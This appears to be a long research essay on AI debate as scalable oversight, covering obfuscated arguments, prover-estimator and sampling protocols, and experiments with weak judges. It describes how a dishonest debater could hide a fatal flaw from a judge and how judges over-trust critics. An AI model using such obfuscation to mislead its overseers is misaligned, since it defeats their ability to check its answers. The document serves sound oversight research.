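With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes the estimate a lot. If the critics had 5 flaws in common, the estimate would be 24, with 7 unseen. With 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 unseen. False objections distort the estimate too. Suppose three of the flaws on each list are imaginary and the other critic didn't report them. The real counts are then 9 and 7, and the estimate drops to 10.5, barely more than the 10 real flaws already found, so someone has to check the flaws before counting them.

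The formula assumes that each critic is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other has found it. This fails if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 obvious flaws, which each critic finds 80% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each critic finds 12 flaws, and 7.2 of these are found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of 12 × 12 / 7.2 = 20 flaws, although there are 30. Together the critics find about 17, so an estimate of 20 would leave about 3 unseen, when the true number is about 13.

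The estimate can also be too high if the critics have different specialities. If one examines only statistics and the other only definitions, they will find few of the same flaws, and the formula will overstate the total. But two critics built on similar models are more likely to make the same mistakes, and a flaw that neither can see adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m. If the drug debate contained ten such flaws besides the 20 in the first calculation, the critics would still report 12, 10 and 6, and the formula would still give 4 unseen flaws when there were really 14. If two copies of one model find the same eight flaws, the formula gives a total of 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, with none unseen, even if both copies misread "death or readmission" as deaths.

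## Flaws that neither debater can locate

In the drug debate, Bob missed the misconception because he shared it. But he could also be certain that Alice's answer is false without knowing which of her sub-claims to dispute. If Alice can't find the false one either, she has made an obfuscated argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but its author may not know where they are. A reviewer who can say only "there must be a bug somewhere" hasn't identified anything to check.

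### A number whose factors nobody can find

Mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of those factors. If N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, although this calculation doesn't reveal that it is 7 × 13. Computers use a more reliable test of this kind, the Miller–Rabin test, on numbers hundreds of digits long. Finding the factors can be far harder. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two large primes chosen at random, and widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

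Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. The debaters only need to consider factors between 1 and its square root, and exactly one lies in that range. Alice splits the range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor. Both debaters can run a primality test, so both know that one of her two claims is false.

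In the prime-counting game, Bob knew the right count for each half and could always dispute the wrong one, but here he has to guess which half is false. If he could reliably pick the false half, he would reach the factor after about 1,024 halvings, so winning this debate is as hard as factoring the number. If he guesses at every split, his chance of reaching the false leaf is about 1 in 2^1024.

Bob can present his own case, which consists of the test result and a proof that the test works. But Alice can give the same reply he gave her, that one of his steps must be wrong but she can't say which.

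Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so it counts in his favour that nobody has found a mistake. His calculation also takes only about two thousand multiplications, and a program could check them all. The danger is greater when the honest argument is too long to check and the honest debater can't explain why a mistake in it would be easy to find.

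### The physics debates of 2020

The team encountered the problem in debates between people, after changing the rules to deal with evasion, ambiguity and misleading splits. Crowd workers had given poor verdicts, so the team had also begun to accept as judges only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answers already.

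Even under these conditions, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the team saw no easier way to find it than checking every claim. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had doubted every part equally, as if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

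As far as the team could tell, all the physics questions they were studying allowed arguments like these. This claim comes from people who took part in the debates, and they gave no success rates. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Models might be better at the strategy than people are. In debates without a fixed structure, it was less clear how much obfuscation helped, because the dishonest debater had plenty of other ways to confuse the judge.

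### Why honest arguments can look the same

The team found no reliable way for judges to recognise obfuscated arguments. If judges could recognise them, these arguments would do little harm. Some honest arguments are also too long for anyone to check fully, and fail if a few steps are wrong. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, with one debater saying an error is unlikely enough to trust the argument and the other disagreeing.

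Suppose two arguments have 1,000 steps each. The honest one has no errors and the obfuscated one has a single error. The judge checks 50 random steps of one argument, without knowing which it is, and finds nothing wrong. This would always happen with the honest argument, but also 95% of the time with the obfuscated one. If she started out undecided, she should now be about 51% confident that the argument is honest. To be confident, she would have to check almost every step, which would make the debate unnecessary.

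A difference between Alice's argument and her actual reasons for her answer isn't enough to catch her, because honest debaters also have to replace their shortcuts with long explanations that a judge can follow. In one honest argument about icebergs, the tree had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, because she hadn't planned which sources she could quote for it. She would have had to restructure that part of her case.

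A reader suggested debating whether an argument is of a suspicious kind. The team thought this was the obvious next step but expected it to be difficult. Tree debate is bad at handling intuitions built from experience, such as when a physicist distrusts an approach because, after hundreds of problems, she has a feeling that it will make things messy.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could explore a small part of an enormous tree and show that the rest was sound. They now think that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. This shrinks the set of problems debate can decide from the complexity classes PSPACE or NEXP to MA. A problem is in MA if every "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that a checker with limited time, who may make random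 choices, can verify with high probability.

A reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote each other's unsupported steps. The team agreed that this works and said they would run debates in much the same way in practice. But it helps only when the arguments are short enough to write down, as in doubly-efficient debate. Iterated amplification has the same difficulty, since someone may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

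### Setting Alice a problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how the same trick defeats a tree only two levels deep. Alice splits the question into sub-questions that she would honestly answer with "I don't know". She answers them all anyway and gets exactly one wrong. Bob doesn't know the answers either, so he has to work through every sub-question, which cancels the time saved by following only one.

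The proposed remedy is to let Bob give Alice a related problem that he constructed so that he already knows the solution. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her which half of the range contains the smaller one. If she can't answer, she had no grounds for her claims about RSA-2048. The idea works only in some cases. The debaters would also need a way to decide which problems are related closely enough to count, and an honest Alice might fail a challenge that was harder than her original question.

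### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to say which of his estimates are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

1. Alice says whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small opening reward if a random draw based on Bob's probability matches her answer.
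2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
5. A random draw from these probabilities selects one combination. The combination rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, and Alice wins or loses points depending on how it compares with Bob's earlier probability.
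6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
7. At a leaf, the judge's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Alice's gain at step 5 is

stake × s × (v − p),

where *v* is the verdict (1 or 0), *p* is Bob's earlier probability, and *s* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of her gain. The random draw tests whether his new probabilities agree with his old one. If they do, Alice gains nothing from it on average.

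Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals. Exactly one interval contains a factor, but neither debater has any information about which. Bob gives the root claim a probability of 0%. He gives each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor, so each sub-claim, "there is no factor here", gets 90%. These probabilities are consistent because in every case Bob considers possible, one sub-claim is false, which makes the root claim false.

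For simplicity, suppose the judge could rule on an interval directly. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" would do no better. If she knew where the factor was, she could pick that interval, say "too high" and gain 0.9. So her argument earns her nothing on average unless she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

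An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who gives false probabilities, and that protection depends on the fractional block sensitivity ρ. Suppose the tree has three levels and ρ = 4 at every split, so the combined verdict can be off by at most four times the largest error in the sub-claim probabilities. If Bob gives a true root claim 10%, he is 90 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, he must be off by at least 22.5 points on some sub-claim. Alice picks the one where he is furthest off. He must then be off by at least 5.6 points at the next level and at least 1.4 at the leaf.

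The stakes rise as Bob's errors shrink, from 1/64 at the first split to 1/16 and 1/4 at the next two and 1 at the leaf. Bob loses about 0.014, either at the leaf or earlier if he switches to the truth on the way down. His lie at the root reduced Alice's opening reward by only about 0.0035, so he would have done better to be honest.

The main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, concerns an Alice who knows the answer to every sub-claim in her tree and whose splits all have a sensitivity of at most ρ. If she is honest, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has. The second part, soundness, says that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with limited computing power can hold her average payoff over many questions to

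P(Alice is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can reduce by computing more. Soundness doesn't depend on the sensitivity of Alice's splits, so making an obfuscated argument fragile doesn't help her. If both parts apply to nearly all the questions, Alice does best by answering nearly all of them correctly. This assumes that she chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response to it.

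Bob's workload grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims at each split. The bound is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where *n* is the length of a claim. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for the 99 studies in the majority example. The margin η also has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 in the three-level example, or it will hide the difference between an honest Alice and a dishonest one. Halving η quadruples the bound. The method is therefore practical only if each claim splits into a handful of sub-claims.

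It is also unclear how anyone would obtain this Bob. The proof starts with a Bob who treats all combinations as equally likely, then adjusts his probabilities whenever a calculation that uses Alice's abilities can distinguish them from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final Bob isn't much larger than Alice. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that no one could run the procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something close to him.

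A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may make arguments that Bob can't rebut. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. That may be enough to train a model, but the engineer with one billing change to approve can't conclude from it that this debate reached the right verdict.

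The theorem above comes from the July 2026 version. That version corrected the error caused by the earlier definition of stability, which is the requirement that small errors in the sub-claims should not change the verdict much. Accounts from 2025 therefore describe a somewhat different scoring rule and a different condition on Alice's arguments.

### A critic who samples by calculated weights

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for arguments that meet the same condition. Alice splits a claim and answers every sub-claim. Bob calculates ρ for her answers, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with calculated probabilities, and the debate continues there until a judge rules on a leaf.

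Bob gets his probabilities by dividing each score from the second calculation of ρ by the total of the scores. These scores add up to at least 1 over every set of answers that could reverse the verdict. Suppose Alice puts the eleven leaves of the drug debate directly under the root and says that all eleven are true. The root holds only if the first two leaves and most of the nine trial results hold.

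| Sub-claim | Score | Chance that Bob picks it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials counted deaths | 1 | 26.3% |
| They allocated patients at random | 1 | 26.3% |
| Each of the nine trial results | 1/5 | 5.3% |

The scores add up to ρ = 3.8, which is within a limit of 4. If only the first sub-claim is false, Bob picks it 26.3% of the time. If five of the trial results are false, which is just enough to overturn the majority, he also has a 26.3% chance of picking one of those five. If he chose among all eleven sub-claims with equal probability, he would test the claim about counting deaths only 9% of the time. He needs to understand how the verdict depends on each sub-claim, but he doesn't need to suspect any particular one.

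This also explains why a false root can't escape indefinitely. If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, at least one of her answers below it is false too. Let B be the set of those false answers. Correcting them would reverse the verdict, so B is a sensitive block and its scores add up to at least 1. All the scores together add up to at most ρ, so

P(Bob picks a false sub-claim) = (sum of scores in B) / (sum of all scores) ≥ 1/ρ.

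The same holds at each level below, so over d levels Bob reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false root, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A tree of this depth with 99 sub-claims at each split has 970,299 leaves. At ten minutes per verdict, a judge would need about 32 hours for 190 runs and around 80 working years to judge every leaf.

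Prover-estimator debate would need an impractically large Bob at this width, but for a majority of 99 a short calculation gives the new weights. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol is therefore a clear improvement for arguments it accepts.

However, the proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs, so a single loss would be very weak evidence that the root is false. The engineer would have to look at how often Alice loses, which is about 1% of runs for a true root and at least 2.5% for a false one if the judge recognises every false leaf. Telling these rates apart takes more runs, and a deeper tree would bring them closer together.

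Systematic mistakes are worse. A reader asked what would happen in prover-estimator debate if judges always found positive-sounding claims more probable. Irving answered that this bias could make the verdict wrong even if people judged every branch, though some protocols may resist certain kinds of systematic error. If the judge in the drug debate also takes "death or readmission" to mean deaths, she will accept the false leaf no matter how often Bob samples it.

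### The limit on any better protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the root is true or false, needs at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d

human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 95% reliability, this is 58. The sampling protocol needs about 190 runs to catch a false root with the same probability, so it is within a small factor of the limit.

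The argument uses the saboteur from the definition of ρ to mislead the checker. If the checker can read only m leaves, there is a sensitive block of leaves that she has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at. Changing the correct verdicts on that block reverses the correct verdict at the root. Unless she reads one of the changed leaves, she sees what she saw before and gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

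Doubly-efficient debate does not contradict this, even though its judge gives only one verdict. Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, so they also count every human judgment that Bob predicts for himself, and he has to predict one for every leaf.

The result also assumes that the leaves are different questions and that human judgment is a black box, so the checker can learn a person's verdict on a leaf only by asking for it. In the billing case, Bob might see from the structure of the code that every yen leaf depends on one rounding function, and so know something about nine leaves without asking about any of them. Classical proof systems gain a great deal of power from examining the code of the program that gives the verdicts, but nobody can read the code of a human judge. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that those methods would carry over. They leave open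 whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### What happens to fragile but true arguments

Both protocols penalise arguments that depend on every detail, even when the arguments are correct. If Alice says that only five of the nine drug trials found fewer deaths, an error in any of the five would overturn the majority. The split then has a ρ of 7, and with a limit of 4 she loses without anyone looking at a trial. She would need at least eight favourable trials to stay within the limit. But the claim may still be true by the standard of evidence the judge agreed to, because five out of nine is a majority.

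Li and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of an argument that rests on many imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for the drug trials but less convincing for the billing change, where one wrong bill does make the claim false. The small billing tree passes the test, since ρ is 3 at each split, but the chance of catching a single false leaf is 1 in 27, the same as on a random path. In the tree with ten sub-claims at each split, a limit of 4 excludes Alice's argument. If the organisers raised the limit to 10, they would need about 30,000 runs to catch a single false leaf with 95% probability, three times as many as there are leaves.

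Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs for a program such as Lean to check, and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A formal checker could handle part of the billing claim. Many plans in business or policy fit neither category, because every step has to work and no program can check the steps.

Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument more robust by supporting each sub-claim with several pieces of evidence. Suppose each of the 27 billing leaves rests on one test that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 leaves are right is 6%. If each leaf instead rests on the majority result of nine such independent tests, that chance rises to about 98%.

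That gain disappears if all the tests for a leaf use the same faulty price list. Neither Bob nor the protocol checks whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that separately. Normally, instability in prover-estimator debate only makes the method less useful, because honest arguments may lose but dishonest ones still aren't rewarded. But if developers rely on several pieces of evidence to create stability, safety depends on that evidence being independent.

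### How much the new results change

In a comment on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. She also found the paper's title, which implies that the method avoids obfuscation, a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment. The corrected version has the same title, although its abstract describes the method only as mitigating the problem.

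Jacob Pfau, who wrote the safety case sketch with Irving and others, asked Barnes to explain. He thought that if obfuscated arguments now only make some honest debaters lose, most people who had worried about them should be reassured. He also wondered whether her concern was that the proof only shows that a small enough Bob exists. Barnes answered that she had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that one can always stop dishonest arguments from winning by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

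Her point also holds for the later protocol. Not rewarding Alice for obfuscation helps when developers use debate for training, because she no longer has a reason to learn it. But the honest physicist with a long, delicate argument about icebergs still can't win, and the judge still doesn't learn the answer.

Barnes also wrote that the stability condition rules out every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. That was true of the condition as she understood it in 2025, which required a parent claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its sub-claims. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it allows small proofs. The work required rises with the proof's size until checking every step would take less work.

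She saw two ways debate could still succeed. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most false claims or because most true claims have a short, stable argument. Second, the honest debaters in 2020 may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She thought exceptions were easy to find, though, such as translating a language without any examples of translated text. A model might learn to do this well yet have no short argument that a particular translation is right.

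The other possibility is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would quickly notice a false sub-claim. People who understand primality tests can usually tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nobody can tell by looking at a range of numbers whether it contains a factor of RSA-2048. A judge who could recognise this difference could trust long, fragile arguments whose false sub-claims the debaters would quickly notice. The lower bound suggests that such a protocol would have to use information about the debaters' understanding that sampling the tree's leaves doesn't reveal.

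How common the problem is remains an empirical question. Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes favoured debates with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She wanted researchers to check whether the judges are right almost every time, because a small but significant improvement over a baseline is little evidence of that. Pfau proposed debates about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

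## Tree debate and flat debate in experiments

In at least two experiments, researchers have compared a debate over sub-tasks with an undivided debate on the same material. The tree debate did better both times. But both experiments measured how much of a list the debaters covered, and neither tested whether a weaker judge can resist a false answer.

### Two tests of coverage

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Debate-Based Large Language Model (LLM) for Complex Task Planning of 6G*, gave language models 110 planning questions about 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. One question was where to put signal-reflecting surfaces in a city to maximise coverage and limit the effect of obstructions. Each question had a reference list of techniques that a good answer should mention. The lists, which several models drafted and people checked, contained about 5,000 keywords in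 total.

In the flat version, one model wrote a list of techniques and a second added whatever it thought was missing. In the tree version, the two models first listed sub-tasks in the same way, then wrote and extended a separate answer for each sub-task. A final step joined the answers. The scores below are average recall, the share of a question's reference keywords that the answer contained.

| Models | Better model alone | Flat debate | Debate on sub-tasks |
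|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 39.6% | 49.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.0% | 38.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.4% | 39.9% | 58.3% |

Flat debate raised recall by up to 10 percentage points, and splitting the task added another 17 to 31. The procedure was only loosely a debate, because the prompts told the second model to add techniques to the first model's list, not to criticise it, and there was no judge. The score also ignored wrong or irrelevant terms, so a longer answer could raise it but not lower it. With 13 sub-tasks, the tree version takes 28 model calls, while flat debate takes two.

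However, more calls did not help flat debate, whose recall fell from 49.8% after one round to 47.1% after two and 45.1% after three. Because the score ignored wrong terms, recall could fall only if the models dropped correct terms when they rewrote the list. The tree version partly avoids this because a model working on one sub-task can't delete the answer to another.

Recall also fell in the tree version, from 81.2% to 72.8% and then 68.5%. By then the models were splitting each question into 20 to 30 sub-tasks, and Lin and colleagues think many of these were redundant or of little value. They increased the rounds of splitting and the rounds within each sub-task at the same time, so it's unclear which change lowered recall. The worst tree result was still well above the best flat one.

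In *Tree-of-Concerns*, by contrast, the five isolated critics argued with an opponent. If a concern about a paper survived, the critic could follow it with up to two more specific ones. The version nearest to flat debate had one general critic instead of the five specialists, but kept the exchange with the opponent and the final review. The researchers tested all versions on 100 papers.

| Version | Model calls per paper | Known limitations covered | Precision |
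|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no debate | 1 | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| One general critic, with debate | about 9 | 7.6% | 24.0% |
| Five critics, one level of follow-up | about 45 | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Five critics, two levels of follow-up | not reported | 37.4% | 22.1% |

The gap between 7.6% and 36.1% is weak evidence about the effect of splitting, because the general critic could raise at most three points about a paper (one opening concern and two follow-ups), and the average paper in the benchmark has 4.6 known limitations. The single prompt in the first row is a better comparison. It asked for up to ten limitations and covered almost as many known ones as the five critics did, at about a thirtieth of the cost ($0.08 per paper against $2.40). The tree's advantage was in precision, since a larger share of the concerns it raised matched a known limitation.

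That advantage disappeared when the critics went one level deeper. The number of follow-up branches rose from 5.2 to 14.8 per paper, but coverage rose by only 1.3 points and precision fell by 18.2, so the researchers stopped at depth 1.

The researchers sorted 100 unmatched concerns from the depth-1 version and judged only 13 to be wrong, so the fall in precision doesn't mean that the extra concerns were false. They considered 40 to be real limitations stated more narrowly than in the benchmark and 27 to be plausible ones that no reviewer had recorded. The other 20 were limitations already acknowledged in the papers. The researchers were judging their own system. Deeper trees probably produce more concerns of the narrow kind, which would lower measured precision even if every concern were true, though users would still have to read them all.

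As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how often tree and flat debates on the same questions lead a weaker judge to a false verdict. Ought's film-review experiment tested decomposition with human evaluators, but on written arguments rather than debates. The 2020 physics debates had trees, opponents and human judges, but the team reported no success rates.

### What flat debate achieves with a weaker judge

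A tree debate takes more work to organise than a flat debate, so it needs to produce better results. Flat debate's results vary a great deal depending on the baseline they are compared with.

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the first broad test and described it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used about five million model calls and nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 usually argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every set when the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random.

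That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side. Debate also passed the harder test of beating a judge who answers alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, but a judge who could read the article did not need the debate. On the other questions, debate had at most a small advantage, and only when the judge was weaker than the debaters "but not too weak".

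Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model chooses which answer to defend. Under consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not. Under debate, the judge did slightly worse than under consultancy when the model was right and much better when it was wrong. This tradeoff is probably good for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

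In the post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) extend their earlier preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from programming and visual logic puzzles to mathematics. As before, the critic may agree with the proposed solution, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

They score the judge by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each label, the F1 score is

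F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases to which the judge correctly gives that label, FP those to which it wrongly gives the label, and FN those from which it wrongly withholds it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for "incorrect" is zero.

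The table compares debate with two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge sees only the solution. In the other, the solution's author also defends it, as in consultancy.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
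| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with giving judges the solution and its defence, and find that debate does better in five of the eight pairings. On mathematics, the defence misled all three judges, so part of debate's gain there only undoes that harm. Compared with whichever simpler arrangement did better, debate is 5 to 15 points better in four pairings, almost the same in three, and 5 points worse in one.

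A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly balanced, even if they are random, while consultancy makes judges lean towards approval. The team replied that plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five pairings where F1 had improved, so the improvement is real but smaller than the F1 scores suggest. The commenter also thought that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an opponent. This matters for safety because no debater in the experiment is trying to get a false answer accepted.

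The pairings that improved were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge was capable enough to check what the critic said. Less capable judges summarised the arguments, and when they did try to check something, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes. How capable the judge must be depends on the task, since the same gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in programming.

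This gives some reason to expect splitting to help. A judge that can't check a whole program may be able to check one function, so smaller claims could bring the judge above the threshold. But smaller claims may also reduce the critic's advantage over the judge. If the judge can assess a leaf as well as the critic can, the split has helped, but debating the leaf adds nothing.

Even the judges above the threshold may have relied too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it gave the right label) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap is probably because critics get harder questions wrong, but the team suspects that the judges were largely accepting the critic's answers without checking them. If so, a tree with the same critic and judge would mostly repeat the critic's errors at each leaf.

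In the original preprint's pairings where debate helped, it mainly reduced false acceptances, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly the same. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the team removed the later rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A full-tree debate might therefore need only one critique per leaf, which would greatly reduce the compute required. The experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggest that further rounds matter more during training if the judge is weak.

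### Narrowing a dispute through cooperation

In single-path debate, competition between the sides narrows a disagreement to one leaf. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to achieve a similar narrowing with models that cooperate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*.

Two models start with a question on which they disagree. In each round, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the premise or step that causes the disagreement), and decides whether to keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The debate ends when the models agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. In the standard debate used for comparison, neither model may change its answer.

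The test used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two much weaker judges. The 620 multiple-choice questions came from three expert-level benchmarks, and on each question exactly one of the two models began with the right answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 57.0% |
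| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model of each pair alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat standard debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and benchmarks. But standard debate is a very weak baseline here, because a coin toss between the two proposed answers would be right 50% of the time. On average, always accepting the stronger model's answer without any discussion would have been slightly more accurate than disagreement resolution. With GLM and Kimi, disagreement resolution reached 67.6%, against 64.9% for Kimi alone, but with GPT-4o and Claude it reached only 56.5%, against 64.4% for Claude alone.

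The judge had little influence on these results. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and when they did, the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Since one model always began with the right answer, that model must have abandoned it in most of the cases where the verdict was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. GPT-4o switched answers especially often, in 86% of its moves, and about two in five of those switches were from right to wrong.

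A judge who accepts whatever the models agree on provides little oversight. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. This assumption sets aside dishonesty, the main problem debate is supposed to solve. If Alice is trying to deceive the judge and Bob is open to persuasion, letting Bob concede means Alice can also win by persuading him.

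The test also leaves out questions on which a shared misconception leads both models to the same wrong answer, because it includes only questions on which they disagree. In the drug debate, two models that both read "death or readmission" as meaning only deaths would agree from the start.

The method is still promising for honest models with a very weak judge. In a further comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by about 3 points with stronger ones. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges also needed a certain level of ability to make use of an argument between opponents.

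The crux also differs from a leaf in a tree debate. A valid split ensures that a false answer has a false sub-claim below it, but two models can settle their crux and still be wrong for a reason neither mentioned. An experimenter could use cooperative discussion to find a disputed claim and a debate to settle it, but nobody seems to have tested that either.

### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether splitting a claim into sub-claims helps a weaker judge, an experimenter would run tree and flat debates on the same claims, with the same debaters, judge, evidence and total number of tokens.

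The token limit has to cover everything the models write, including the split and any final synthesis. Suppose the drug debate gets 60,000 tokens. The tree could use 5,000 for the split and 5,000 for each of its eleven threads, while the flat debate could use all 60,000 in one transcript. That transcript would be about 45,000 words, or roughly three hours of reading. The judge should have the same total reading time in both forms, because otherwise the results may reflect the judge's patience.

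A second control would spend the same 60,000 tokens on twelve separate flat debates of 5,000 each and combine the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance. If the flat debates do as well as the tree, the tree's advantage comes from more critics and more verdicts rather than from splitting the question. Elasky and colleagues ran a related check, adding a second consultant to consultancy. They report that this did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems, but they didn't repeat the check on the logic puzzles.

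The experimenter should give every critic access to all nine trial reports, even a critic responsible for only one claim. If the flat critic can search all nine and each thread's critic sees only one, the effect of unequal access will look like an effect of the structure. The debaters should also write the splits themselves, including the dishonest ones, because a test that starts with an expert's careful split would leave out one of the main ways a tree can fail.

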